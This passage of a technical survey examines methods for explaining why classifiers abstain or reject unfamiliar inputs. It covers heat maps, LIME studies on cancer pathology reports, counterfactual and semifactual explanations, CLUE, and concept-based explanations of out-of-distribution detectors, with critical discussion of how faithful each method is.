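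The same choice arises for other measures of uncertainty. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) discusses Shapley methods, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. These methods explain whichever quantity the developer gives them, such as the width of a prediction interval or the variance of the predictions.

*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) describes another approach, which runs several versions of a network on one input, computes an attribution for each, and scores every feature by the variance of its weights. A pixel then stands out if its influence differs between versions. However, these scores do not divide the prediction's uncertainty among the features. If the ink has weights of 1 and −1 in two versions and the lesion has −1 and 1, both features have a high variance even though their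 contributions cancel in each version.

Some heat maps published as explanations of an abstention show the evidence for a class instead. In *RISAN*, Kalra, Shah and Manwani (2021) trained a network that computes a class score f(x) and a rejection width ρ(x), and abstains when f(x) lies between −ρ(x) and ρ(x). They present their heat maps as showing the areas that led the network to abstain. But for a rejected picture of a cat, one map highlights the body and legs as evidence for "cat", and another highlights the head as evidence for "dog". They infer that the network abstained because it found features of both.

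That is a reasonable guess, but both maps explain an auxiliary output, not f(x) or ρ(x). This output shares the network's earlier layers and is used only to help training. A composite animal with a dog's head and upper body and a cat's legs and tail is a more informative case. The abstaining network rejected it, while an ordinary network classified it as a dog. The conflict was certainly in this picture, but the maps still don't show that it caused the rejection.

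### Abstentions with a known cause

The true cause of an abstention is usually unknown, so a heat map can't be checked against it. Thulasidasan and colleagues knew the cause in their experiments with smudges and monkeys because they had created it by randomising labels.

The maps combine two methods that trace an output back through the network. One finds which features in the last convolutional layer raise the output and where in the image they occur. The map for the smudged picture highlighted the smudge. The network also answered correctly without the smudge, which is stronger evidence that the smudge caused the abstention because it tests the cause directly.

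The experiment with monkeys was harder because the class included chimpanzees, macaques and baboons, so the network could not look for one fixed shape, as it could with the smudge. The map still highlighted the monkey's features, but the map for a network trained on correct labels might highlight the same features when that network answers "monkey". The map shows where the evidence is in the image, but it does not show that the labels were random, which is known only because the experimenters randomised them.

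Thulasidasan and colleagues give only a few example maps and do not report how often the maps found the right cause. Their results show that a heat map can locate the cause of a learned abstention, but not how reliably.

In a third experiment, they blurred 20% of the images and randomised the labels of the blurred training images. The network again abstained on most of the blurred test images. It was right on about 79% of the images it answered, while an ordinary network was right on 63% of all images and did no better than chance on the blurred ones. They showed no heat map for this experiment, and a useful one is hard to imagine because the blur covers the whole picture.

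Researchers have also tested heat maps by adding a known cause of unfamiliarity to the input. *A Novel Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection Approach for Spiking Neural Networks* (2022) adds a square of 5 by 5 pixels near a corner of handwritten digits and checks whether the heat map highlights it. The paper assumes that the square pushes the image out of distribution. This is true of the data, because only the square changed, but not necessarily of the detector. If the detector already scored the plain digit as unusual because of its slant, a map that highlighted the slant would be faithful to the detector but fail the test.

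### Words behind abstentions on cancer reports

The most detailed studies of real abstentions use written pathology reports. US cancer registries record the organ where each tumour began, its primary site, and want to automate part of this work. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2020), in *Why I'm not Answering*, trained a network with an abstain output on reports from Louisiana and Kentucky. When choosing among 70 sites, it abstained on 24% of test reports and got 98.8% of the rest right. An ordinary network got 92.0% of all the test reports right, but it matched the abstaining network on the reports that network answered, so the benefit of abstaining came from identifying the difficult reports.

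Dhaubhadel and colleagues applied LIME to 320 correctly classified and 320 abstained reports for each of three cancers to find out what made the abstained reports difficult. LIME's weights explain the choice of site for a correctly classified report and the abstain output for an abstained one.

Words beginning with "metast", such as "metastatic", were an obvious possible cause of abstention, because when a cancer has spread, the report may describe tissue from one organ while the registry's label names another. The table shows the number of reports that contained such a word, the number in which LIME rated it important, and the number in which its most important occurrence favoured the output LIME was explaining.

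| Cancer and outcome (320 reports each) | Contained "metast" | LIME picked it out | It favoured the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, correct | 150 | 101 | 0 |
| Breast, abstained | 171 | 154 | 109 |
| Lung, correct | 127 | 91 | 7 |
| Lung, abstained | 208 | 176 | 55 |
| Prostate, correct | 99 | 44 | 6 |
| Prostate, abstained | 171 | 107 | 39 |

In reports the network classified correctly, "metast" nearly always counted against the chosen site. In breast cancer reports where the network abstained, the word favoured abstention in 71% of the cases where LIME picked it out. This share was 31% for lung cancer and 36% for prostate cancer, so for those cancers the word usually counted against abstaining. Out of all 320 abstained reports for each cancer, "metast" was a reason to abstain in 34% for breast, 17% for lung and 12% for prostate.

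Dhaubhadel and colleagues wrote that it was difficult to tell, without further work, whether LIME was correctly identifying the reports in which metastasis was irrelevant to the abstention. There was no record of why the network had abstained on each report, and they lacked the resources to create one. A low count could mean that metastasis seldom caused abstentions or that LIME often missed it.

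The evidence about lymph nodes is weaker still. The paper lists them among the causes of many mistakes, but "node" favoured abstention in only 18 of the 232 abstained reports where LIME picked it out. Dhaubhadel and colleagues suggest that "node" may help the network answer, because the particular nodes doctors examine can be characteristic of a cancer.

A keyword search would have missed another finding, which depends on context. LIME picked out the word "lung" in 139 abstained lung reports, and in 44 of them the word favoured abstention. Dhaubhadel and colleagues examined the surprising cases in which an organ's name favoured abstention and found that the reports discussed several parts of the body.

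They also argue that LIME's weights distinguish correct from abstained reports far better than the presence of a word does. Two features of the comparison inflate this advantage. First, they tested eight of LIME's most common words, chosen because a medical expert thought they would help to tell the two groups apart, and tests on such words will tend to find differences. Second, the weights in the two groups explain different outputs. "Breast" favoured the chosen site in all 320 correct breast reports and counted against abstention in 186 of the 198 abstained ones where LIME picked it out. A word that was good evidence for breast cancer in both groups would show the same change of sign.

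### Four sources of error in a million reports

In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025), Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues from the same group later looked for patterns across thousands of explanations. They used 1.04 million reports and concentrated on histology, the type of cancer as seen under a microscope. An ordinary network choosing among 599 types got 78.6% right. The abstaining network had to withhold an answer on 78.5% of reports to reach the registries' target of 97% accuracy.

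LIME was too slow for this. It took several minutes per report to give repeatable results, or about 80 hours for 1,000 reports, while gradient-times-input took 50 minutes. The network represents each word as a list of numbers. Gradient-times-input multiplies this list by the gradient, number by number, and adds up the products to get one weight per occurrence of the word. Dhaubhadel and colleagues first subtracted the average list over all words from each word's list, so that the weight measures how a word differs from a typical one.

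They then added up the weights of each word within a report and put the totals in a table with a row for each report and a column for each important word. Principal component analysis reduced the columns to a few combinations of words that account for most of the variation between reports. For lung cancer, the first two combinations accounted for 69% of the variation. The reports that the network answered formed three rays when plotted on these two axes, dominated by "adenocarcinoma", "squamous" and "small". Reports with conflicting words lay beside the rays. The reports on which the network abstained were much more mixed.

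From about 13,000 explanations, Dhaubhadel and colleagues identified four sources of error:

- **Overlapping classes.** One report mentions both "squamous carcinoma" and "non-small cell carcinoma". The first is a type of the second, but the network has to treat them as separate answers.
- **Label noise.** A breast report describes invasive ductal carcinoma, while the registry's label is "mixed ductal and lobular carcinoma". The registrar may have relied on other documents.
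- **Insufficient information.** Some breast reports contain none of the words that identify a type. The network can still get many of them right by choosing ductal carcinoma, which is by far the most common.
- **Conflicting evidence.** A report contains "squamous" but also "small", which points to another type.

These are forms of ambiguity, unreliable labelling and missing information, not novelty. That fits how the network learned to abstain, since its training loss rewards abstention on reports that are hard to label, whether or not they are unusual. Dhaubhadel and colleagues therefore suggest leaving mislabelled and uninformative reports out of training, having experts annotate the conflicting ones more carefully, and penalising the network less for confusing a cancer type with a broader category that includes it. They have not yet shown that any of these changes improves the network.

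The analysis was also unlikely to identify novelty as a reason for abstaining, because it included only the four most common histologies for each organ. These made up 82% of lung reports and 90% of breast reports. When the histology was rarer, the network abstained on 96% of lung reports and 98% of breast reports. Rarer histologies are the closest thing in these data to unfamiliar inputs, so a lack of training examples may explain many of the abstentions that the analysis left out.

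The 2020 study also contains a hint of this. When Dhaubhadel and colleagues ran that network on reports from Utah and New Jersey, states that had supplied no training data, its abstention rate for histology rose from 39% to 47%. Either unfamiliar wording or a larger share of ambiguous cases could explain the increase.

Another limitation is that, for abstained reports, the 2025 weights explain the network's second choice, the type it would have named if it could not abstain, rather than the abstain output. When the weights for "squamous" and "small" point in opposite directions, conflict is a plausible reason for abstaining, but the method does not measure whether either word raised the probability of abstention. LIME's 2020 weights, despite their flaws, address that question directly.

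The names of the four sources are also human interpretations of where reports fall on a plot. When a report's wording clearly indicates one type but the registry recorded another, Dhaubhadel and colleagues call it label noise, although the network might instead have missed a phrase that justified the label. They read 29 reports that the network had wrongly classified as squamous cell carcinoma and found that these supported their interpretation, but the network had not abstained on any of these reports.

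### Heat maps that produce the score

For unfamiliar images, one way to avoid a mismatch between the heat map and the abstention rule is to make the map first and compute the score from it. *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hornauer and Belagiannis, 2023) leaves a trained classifier unchanged and trains a second network, a decoder, to turn the classifier's features and predicted class into a heat map.

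For familiar training images, the decoder learns to produce a map of zeros. For each image from a separate set of unfamiliar ones, Hornauer and Belagiannis take the class that the classifier predicts and find the familiar image of that class with the most similar features. The decoder's target is the difference between the two pictures, pixel by pixel:

h = norm(x_familiar) − norm(x_unfamiliar),

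where norm rescales the pixel values to lie between −1 and 1. At test time, the system takes the strongest of the three colour values at each pixel of the map, ignoring its sign, and averages over all pixels. It rejects the image if this average is above a threshold.

With a network trained on CIFAR-10, the heat-map method reached an average AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.917 for the energy score. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, the heat-map method also accepted 15% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 38% for the energy score. For CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.867, compared with 0.821. The comparison somewhat favours the heat-map method, because its decoder was trained on 10,000 unfamiliar images and the energy score used none.

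Because the score is an average of the map, the map shows exactly which pixels contributed to it. But these are pixels of the decoder's output, and the decoder receives only the features that the classifier computed from the photograph. A bright area beside the lesion means that the decoder predicted a difference there, but changing the photograph in that area would not necessarily lower the score.

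The training targets also mix relevant with irrelevant differences. The nearest clean photograph to an inked one will show another patient's lesion, with a different outline, skin tone and lighting. Subtracting the two images marks all of these differences along with the ink. In the examples that Hornauer and Belagiannis show from unfamiliar collections, the maps respond over the entire image. That may be right when an object classifier is shown a landscape, but it does little to help a doctor find a pen mark.

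They also brightened a picture of a horse until much of it became hard to recognise. The map flagged most of the image but still marked the head as familiar. This makes sense if the map shows where recognisable features remain, but it would be misleading as an account of the cause, because the brightening affected the whole picture.

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) uses a similar idea for tables of patient data. Its uncertainty score combines the errors in reconstructing each input feature, and the explanation is the list of those errors. *GAIA* (2023) instead uses attribution for the detection itself, treating abnormal attribution gradients as evidence that an image is unfamiliar.

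### Where highlighted regions mislead

LIME chooses its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different weights. In 2025, Dhaubhadel and colleagues found that with the default of 5,000 copies, explanations of reports of up to 3,000 words changed from run to run. They needed about 50,000 copies for repeatable results, and in 2020 they had used 100,000. When a text has nearly as many words as there are copies, the fit has little information about each word. Ribeiro and colleagues had considered the method fairly robust to the random choice of copies.

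Explanations may be least stable where abstention is most common. *ECSEL* (2026) tested an input to which a small neural network gave a probability of about 0.5. Across five random seeds, the feature rankings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.785, where 1 is perfect agreement. The test covered only one input, and the weights explained a label rather than an abstention, but a system that follows Chow's rule abstains on such borderline cases. Using more copies can make an explanation repeatable without making it faithful. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) therefore measures the variation between seeds separately, as a floor for judging other changes in the weights.

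Other methods also give less useful explanations for uncertain inputs. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added columns of random noise to tables of data, retrained the models and computed weights with SHAP, a widely used Shapley method. Most of the weight stayed on the real features when epistemic uncertainty was low, but it shifted substantially towards the noise when uncertainty was high. The models may have relied on the noise because they had little other information to use, in which case the weights would be faithful but still useless to a doctor.

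Methods that grey out patches are especially problematic for explaining familiarity scores. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) notes that such methods implicitly assume the altered images still belong to the original distribution. Covering the ink with a grey square may lower the photograph's familiarity score even further. LIME could then indicate that the ink had made the photograph more familiar.

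Even a stable and faithful weight doesn't show what is wrong with the region it marks. The map may highlight the ink because of its colour, because it hides the border of the lesion, or because similar marks had unreliable labels in training. Each cause calls for a different response, but the map is the same for all three. Other causes aren't confined to a region. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned pictures as "retro", which no choice of present and absent patches can explain. Dim lighting is a similar case. If the network abstained because it could not tell whether the lesion had grown since last year, the map can't highlight the missing earlier photograph.

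## Showing what change would have produced an answer

A counterfactual for an abstention is the smallest change to the input after which the system gives an answer. If the system abstains on a photograph of a lesion with ink beside it, a counterfactual shows whether it would have labelled the same photograph without the ink. A heat map that highlights the ink doesn't show this. Some counterfactuals also suggest a remedy, since a doctor can wipe off the ink and take the photograph again.

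### The smallest change that gets an answer

In *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, Artelt and colleagues write the search for a counterfactual as an optimisation problem. If the system abstains when its certainty r(x) is below a threshold θ, the counterfactual x′ of a rejected input x solves

minimise ‖x − x′‖₁ subject to r(x′) ≥ θ.

The method minimises the sum of the absolute changes to all features. This favours solutions that leave most features unchanged, which are easier to understand.

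Learning vector quantization is a type of classifier that stores one or more labelled prototypes for each class and gives an input the label of the nearest one. One measure of its certainty is

r(x) = (d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁),

where d₁ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype and d₂ the squared distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. Certainty is 0 halfway between the two and 1 at a prototype.

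Suppose each input is a single number, the two classes have prototypes at 0 and 10, and the threshold is 0.5. The system then answers only if d₂ is at least three times d₁.

| Input | d₁ | d₂ | Certainty | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 36 | 0.38 | abstain |
| 3.66 | 13.4 | 40.2 | 0.50 | answer |
| −40 | 1,600 | 2,500 | 0.22 | abstain |
| −13.66 | 186.6 | 559.8 | 0.50 | answer |

Input 4 lies between the classes, and moving it by 0.34 towards the prototype at 0 is enough to get an answer. Input −40 is far from both prototypes, so the difference between its two distances is small compared with their sum. It has to move by more than 26 to get an answer. Both inputs would get the same message, "certainty below 0.5", but the sizes of the counterfactuals suggest that something different is wrong with each.

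Changing the input from −40 to −13.66 produces an answer but does not make the input familiar. The new input is still farther from the nearest prototype than the prototypes are from each other. If the training data lie within a few units of the prototypes, the system is answering on an input unlike any it was trained on. The counterfactual correctly identifies the change required to satisfy the rule, but the rule only compares distances with each other and does not limit how large they can be.

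### Tests with noisy features

How hard it is to find a counterfactual depends on the measure of certainty. For the measure above, Artelt and colleagues solve a series of convex optimisation problems, which computers can do efficiently, and keep the smallest change. If certainty is the distance to the boundary between classes, the problems are linear and even faster to solve. Class probabilities make the problem harder, so they use either a general-purpose solver or an approximation that guarantees the classifier will answer on the altered input but may alter the input more than necessary.

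They tested the method on four tabular datasets, on wines, breast tumours, liver fibrosis and pregnancies. As in the earlier test of decision trees, they explained only abstentions they had caused by adding noise to 30% of the features, and counted how many of the noisy features each counterfactual changed. In a separate test, they counted all the features each counterfactual changed. The table gives the averages for the breast tumour dataset, which has 30 features, 9 of them noisy.

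| Measure of certainty | Features changed | Noisy features included |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the boundary | 4.2 | 45% |
| Relative distance to prototypes | 12.7 | 99% |
| Class probability | 26.0 | 100% |

The result for class probabilities is weaker evidence than it looks, because a counterfactual that changes 26 of 30 features at random would include 87% of the noisy ones on average. As a baseline counterfactual, Artelt and colleagues used the nearest training example that the system accepts. It differed from the tumour record in all 30 features, so it included every noisy one without identifying the cause. They did not report how many of the changed features were free of noise. The boundary measure has the opposite problem, because its counterfactual changes only four features and so can include at most four of the nine noisy ones.

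These algorithms work only for prototype classifiers, whereas the decision trees work for any reject option. Counterfactuals computed from the trees changed between 0.5 and 1.4 features on average, which helps explain why they found so few of the noisy features. Where the average was below 1, some counterfactuals must have changed no features.

A further problem is that these counterfactuals show what would change the tree's decision, not the system's. With one classifier on the fibrosis data, the tree rejected only 31% of the inputs that the system had rejected. Artelt and colleagues did not report how often the system would have answered on the altered inputs. A developer can find out by running each altered input through the system. *I do not know! but why?* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2023) later developed this local approach further for example-based explanations.

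### Changes that would not have helped

A semifactual is a large change to the input after which the system would still abstain. A doctor who reads "The system would have abstained even if the light had been better" knows that better light alone won't help. In the example with prototypes, moving the input from −40 to −14 more than doubles the certainty, to 0.49, but the system still abstains.

Philosophers and psychologists have studied such statements for decades. Experiments described in *Even if Explanations* (2023) found that counterfactuals lead people to think about alternatives that would have changed the outcome, while semifactuals lead them to think about alternatives that would not. The change in a semifactual should be large, because larger differences make it more convincing, according to *Even-if Explanations* (2024). Saying that the system would still have abstained if the light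 had been 1% brighter tells a user little.

Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Even if*, were the first to apply semifactuals to abstentions. They look for the altered input x′ that minimises

C₁ · max(r(x′) − θ, 0) + C₂ · max(r(x) − r(x′), 0) − C₃ · ‖x′ − x‖₂,

plus a penalty for changing many features. The first term penalises inputs on which the system would answer, and the second penalises inputs on which it would be less certain than on the original. The third term rewards large changes. To get several different semifactuals, they repeat the search with a penalty for reusing features.

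Artelt and Hammer tested this with the same four tables and the same kind of noise, computing three semifactuals for each abstention. Between 40% and 100% of the semifactuals met the definition, depending on the data and the classifier. They included between 8% and 21% of the noisy features. Artelt and Hammer consider a low share a good sign, because a semifactual should point to features that did not matter. But each semifactual changed only about one feature, so even a random choice would have left out most of the noisy features.

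Semifactuals can also mislead when an abstention has more than one cause. Suppose the ink and the dim light would each have been enough to make the system abstain. The system would then have abstained even without the ink, and it would also have abstained even in better light. A doctor given these two statements could conclude that neither the ink nor the light mattered, although both did. Artelt and Hammer mention a different risk, that someone could use semifactuals to convince people that they cannot change a decision. They recommend a user study because it is unclear whether semifactuals help people understand such systems.

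### CLUE and its user study

Photographs need a different method because they have thousands of pixels, and few combinations of pixel values look like a photograph of anything. A direct search tends to find small, meaningless changes that make the network confident. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a network was uncertain about a handwritten digit. Changing the pixels in the direction that lowered uncertainty fastest produced something that looked like noise, but the network was confident about it.

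Their method, counterfactual latent uncertainty explanations (CLUE), searches only among inputs that a generative model can produce. The model is an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on the same kind of data as the classifier. An encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers z, called its latent code, and a decoder g turns the code back into an image. In its basic form, CLUE looks for the code that minimises

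H(g(z)) + λ · ‖g(z) − x₀‖₁,

where x₀ is the original image, H is the classifier's uncertainty, and λ sets how strongly the search avoids large changes. The search starts from the code of the original image. At each step, it decodes the current code, computes the uncertainty and the size of the change, and adjusts the code to reduce their weighted sum. It stops after at most 35 steps, and the user sees the difference between the final image and the original.

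CLUE finds a similar input with less uncertainty, not the smallest change that would end the abstention. Antorán and colleagues treated roughly the 20% most uncertain test inputs as rejected, but CLUE's formula contains no rejection threshold, so the search may stop before the classifier would answer or continue well past that point.

To test whether CLUE removes real ambiguity, the researchers trained a second generative model on real data, used it to generate artificial data, and trained the classifier on that artificial data. Because they knew the process behind the artificial data, they could compute how ambiguous each altered input really was. They combined the ambiguity removed and the size of the change into a score from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). On handwritten digits, CLUE scored 0.27, compared with 0.50 for a method that replaces selected parts of the input and 0.68 for a single step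 along the gradient. On data about law students, which have only four features, the replacement method scored 0.51, better than CLUE's 0.64.

They also ran one of the few user studies of explanations for uncertainty. Participants saw one example the classifier was uncertain about and one it was certain about, then predicted whether it would be certain about a new case. The groups differed only in where the certain example came from. Each group had ten graduate students in machine learning, who answered nine questions about the law students and nine about whether defendants would reoffend.

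| Source of the certain example | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.22% |
| Other people's choice of a similar real case | 62.22% |
| Random choice of a real case | 61.67% |
| One step along the gradient | 52.78% |

Examples from CLUE clearly helped people predict the classifier's behavior, which is a harder test than whether they find an explanation convincing. Examples from the gradient helped less than random ones, so an explanation can leave people with a worse understanding than a randomly chosen example would. But the data had only four and seven features, and the participants were not experts on law students or defendants. The new cases also came from ordinary test data, so the study did not test unfamiliar inputs.

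### When the generative model has never seen the input

Unfamiliar inputs are a particular problem for CLUE because the autoencoder may be unable to reproduce them. Antorán and colleagues describe it as an advantage that CLUE returns the nearest in-distribution equivalent of an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. But an autoencoder trained only on clean photographs has not learned to draw ink. The altered photograph will probably have no ink in it, so the difference image will highlight the ink whether or not it made the classifier uncertain.

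Their own tests with small autoencoders show this effect. Encoding and decoding an uncertain digit, without any search, greatly reduced the classifier's uncertainty about it. The resulting explanations highlighted details that the autoencoder couldn't reproduce rather than those that had made the classifier uncertain. Larger autoencoders led to smaller changes and equally low uncertainty.

Antorán and colleagues point out that developers can train a powerful autoencoder on unlabelled data, which are often easier to get. If these data included inked photographs, the autoencoder could learn to keep the ink, and its removal would then be evidence about the classifier. Developers cannot collect examples of everything unfamiliar in advance, but they can encode and decode the original photograph without searching. If the ink disappears at this point, its absence from the final image is no evidence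 that it caused the uncertainty.

### Several counterfactuals for one input

An input can have many counterfactuals, and showing only one may hide why the classifier abstained. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) shows an ambiguous digit that small changes can turn into a clear 7 or a clear 9. Someone who saw only the 9 would learn how to make the digit clearer, but not that the classifier was uncertain between 7 and 9.

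Ley and colleagues developed three variants of CLUE. The first, δ-CLUE, starts the search from many random points and keeps it within a distance δ of the original latent code. Many of the resulting counterfactuals were redundant, so ∇-CLUE searches for several at once and rewards differences between them. Its counterfactuals were more varied, with only a small increase in average uncertainty.

GLAM-CLUE is designed for speed. It learns one shift for each class, which it adds to the latent code of every uncertain input in that class. After 17.6 seconds of training, GLAM-CLUE took about 0.024 seconds per digit, compared with 4.68 seconds for CLUE. When Ley and colleagues applied the shift for 4s to uncertain 4s, the classifier labelled 98% of the results as 4, compared with 87% for CLUE.

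The drawback of this speed is that every uncertain 4 gets the same shift. The shift shows how uncertain 4s typically differ from clear ones, which may help a developer improve the classifier, but it is weak evidence about why the classifier was uncertain about a particular 4. A shift learned to produce clear 4s also won't show that the digit could have been a 9. Ley and colleagues did not test any of the variants on people.

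Showing several counterfactuals creates extra work, since a doctor given ten altered photographs must decide which of them matter. When a classifier abstains because an input is ambiguous, one clear example of each plausible class may be enough. For an unfamiliar input, there is no obvious set of examples to show, because there may be many ways to make it look more like the training data.

### Making an unfamiliar input familiar in two steps

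In *Two-step counterfactual generation for OOD examples*, Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2023) distinguish between features that help to tell the classes apart and features that don't, such as the background of a photograph. An unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), input is near-OOD if it resembles the training data only in the second kind of feature, and far-OOD if it resembles the data in neither.

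In their example, a classifier trained to recognise shapes from red triangles and blue circles receives a purple hexagon. Changing its colour gives a blue hexagon, which is near-OOD, and then changing its shape gives a blue circle, which is familiar. Keeping the steps separate shows how much each kind of feature contributed. If the colour has to change a lot and the shape only a little, colour was the main reason the input was unfamiliar.

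To sort the features, Keshtmand and colleagues first combine them using principal component analysis. They then look for a small group of the combined features that predicts the class well while the rest predict it poorly. They fit Gaussian distributions to the training data for each group, then alter the input to make it more probable under one group's distributions and then under the other's. On tabular data, the resulting counterfactuals were more realistic than those from the other methods they tested, and less likely to count as out-of-distribution.

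The example also shows a weakness of the sorting step. Every red shape in the training data is a triangle and every blue one is a circle, so colour predicts the class as well as shape does. Sorting features by how well they predict the class therefore doesn't reveal which of the two the classifier uses. The same problem could arise with skin lesions, for example if most of the malignant ones came from a clinic with a different camera.

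The steps also only have to bring the input closer to the training data, as measured by the fitted Gaussian distributions, and may leave its score below the threshold of the detector that rejected it. These counterfactuals are therefore better evidence of how an input differs from the training data than of why a particular detector rejected it.

### Abstaining because a counterfactual is near or far

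In the methods described so far, the system abstains first, and a separate procedure then looks for a counterfactual. Two recent systems compute counterfactuals first and use their distance from the original input as the abstention score. These counterfactuals are altered inputs to which the classifier would give a different label.

*L2loRe* (Punzi, Pellungrini and Giannotti, 2024) uses this distance as a measure of certainty. It generates counterfactuals with an existing method that extracts simple rules from the classifier's behaviour near the input. It abstains if the closest counterfactual is within a threshold distance of the input. It can then describe that counterfactual in words as the reason, so the explanation is part of the calculation that led to the abstention.

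Early results on six tabular datasets, with 200 test cases each, were mixed. On data about reoffending, accuracy on answered inputs rose from 72% to 83%, but the system abstained on 60% of cases. On data about student success, accuracy rose from 78% to 89%, and the system abstained on 46% of cases. On wine data, accuracy hardly changed. Punzi and colleagues did not compare these results with simpler rules, such as a threshold on the top probability.

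The system is designed for ambiguous inputs and would handle many unfamiliar ones badly. In the example with prototypes at 0 and 10, the label changes at 5. Input 4 is 1 away from this boundary, while input −40 is 45 away. The system would therefore be far more certain about −40, even though it looks like nothing in the training data.

Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, use a related score to detect unfamiliar images. They work with the features h(x) from the network's second-to-last layer and find a counterfactual c_y for every class y other than the predicted one. The score is the average over these classes of

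‖c_y − h(x)‖ / ‖h(x) − μ‖,

where μ is the mean of the training features. The system rejects an image if its score is below a threshold. The idea is that unfamiliar images tend to lie closer to the boundaries between classes than familiar ones do.

With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, the score reached an average AUROC of 0.971 on four sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.815 for the energy score. When the threshold accepted 95% of familiar images, 14% of unfamiliar ones also passed, compared with 55% for energy. On CIFAR-10, the method's AUROC was 0.935, about the same as the best alternatives. With photographs in 200 classes as the familiar set, the average AUROC was 0.926, but 74% of unfamiliar images still passed on the hardest of the four test sets. The CIFAR-100 test did not include the harder near-OOD images from CIFAR-10.

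### Are the examples shown the ones behind the score?

Stoica and colleagues also use the search to explain a rejection. They show the user the training images closest to the input in the predicted class, called like neighbours, and the closest in each other class, called unlike neighbours. In one example, a network trained on the digits 0 to 5 received an 8 and labelled it 3. The nearest 3s looked quite different, and the 8's features were closer to those of a 2. Stoica and colleagues argue that a user can see from this that the digit is something new.

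The way the system finds its counterfactuals determines whether these images are the ones behind the score. In the simpler of two versions, the counterfactual is the nearest training example that the network assigns to another class, so the unlike neighbours largely coincide with the points used in the score. In the other version, the system starts from such an example but copies only some of its features into the input. The resulting mixture is usually closer to the input than any training example is, and no image corresponds to it.

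On familiar CIFAR-10 images, the average score was 0.14 with mixtures and 0.32 with training examples. For unfamiliar house numbers, the averages were 0.07 and 0.19. Users of the mixture version therefore see images that are typically more than twice as far from the input as the points used to compute the score. The mixture version gave better results on CIFAR-10, while the simpler version did better on CIFAR-100.

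Two other parts of the explanation don't match the calculation in either version. The like neighbours don't affect the score, even though much of the argument for calling the 8 new is that it barely resembles the nearest 3s. The score also depends on the distance to the mean μ, which the user never sees.

The distance to the mean can decide the outcome. Suppose the only training examples are the prototypes at 0 and 10, so μ is 5, and the counterfactual is the nearest example of the other class. An ordinary input at 0 scores 10/5 = 2, while an input at −40 scores 50/45 = 1.1. The input at −40 is five times as far from the other class, but it scores lower because it is also much farther from the mean. A user who saw only the neighbours could not tell that the distance to the mean had lowered the score.

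The neighbours are still real training examples, and comparing the input with them may help a person judge whether it is new. But the evidence for this is a few examples of digits, and Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the explanations on users. On the digits task, 44% of the unfamiliar digits passed at the usual threshold, so a user would see no explanation of a rejection for them.

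### Realistic changes and true causes

Counterfactuals taken from the training examples are always realistic, while generated ones may not be. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) cites earlier work in which up to 30% of generated counterfactuals were out of distribution in some domains. Another unfamiliar input is of little use in explaining why the original was too unfamiliar. But the same paper notes that training examples make poor counterfactuals when none of them is close to the input, which is usually the case when the input is unfamiliar.

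Even a realistic counterfactual may not undo the cause of the abstention. Suppose the system answers when a familiarity score is at least 5, and a clean photograph of a lesion would score 6. Ink beside the lesion lowers the score to 4. Erasing the ink would restore the score to 6, but slightly sharpening the lesion's border might raise it to 5 with a much smaller change to the pixels. The sharper border would then be the counterfactual, because it is the smaller change that gets an answer. This counterfactual is correct by definition, since the system would answer on the altered photograph, but a doctor who thought the blurry border had caused the abstention would refocus the camera and leave the ink in place.

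## Describing a detector's decisions with learned concepts

A heat map can mark the ink beside a lesion, but it can't show which property of the ink led to the abstention. Concept explanations are meant to identify that property. A concept is a direction in a network's internal features that people can recognise as a property, such as "furry skin". In *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (2023), Choi, Raghuram and colleagues presented what they believe is the first method for explaining an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector with concepts.

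### From features to concepts and back

Choi and colleagues cut a trained classifier in two at one of its layers. The first part turns a photograph into features, with one list of numbers for each small area of the photograph. The second part turns the features into class probabilities. They then check whether a set of concepts captures what the detector needs:

1. They compute concept scores. Each concept is a vector of length 1, and an area's score is the inner product of its features with that vector. An area with features (3, 4) scores 3 · 0.6 + 4 · 0.8 = 5 for the concept (0.6, 0.8) and 0 for the concept (0.8, −0.6).
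2. A small additional network, g, estimates the original features from the concept scores alone.
3. They pass these rebuilt features through the second part of the classifier and run the detector on the result.
4. They compare the labels and the detector's scores with those from the original features.

There are far fewer concepts than features, so information is lost on the way. Detection completeness measures how much of the detector's performance survives:

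(AUROC with rebuilt features − 0.5) / (AUROC with original features − 0.5).

Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, so completeness is 0 if the rebuilt features are useless to the detector and 1 if they work as well as the originals. If the AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.88, completeness is (0.88 − 0.5) / (0.90 − 0.5) = 0.95. Classification completeness is the same ratio for the classifier's accuracy, with the accuracy of random guessing in place of 0.5.

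A second measure, concept separability, checks whether the concept scores differ clearly between the images that the detector accepts and those it rejects. Choi and colleagues take each concept's strongest score anywhere in an image, which gives one list of scores per image. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean lists for accepted and rejected images, and S is a matrix that describes the spread within the two groups, separability is

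(μ₂ − μ₁)ᵀ S⁻¹ (μ₂ − μ₁).

With a single concept, this is the squared difference between the means divided by the spread. The groups are based on the detector's decisions, so a familiar image that it wrongly rejects counts as rejected. This grouping is right for explaining what the detector does rather than what it should have done.

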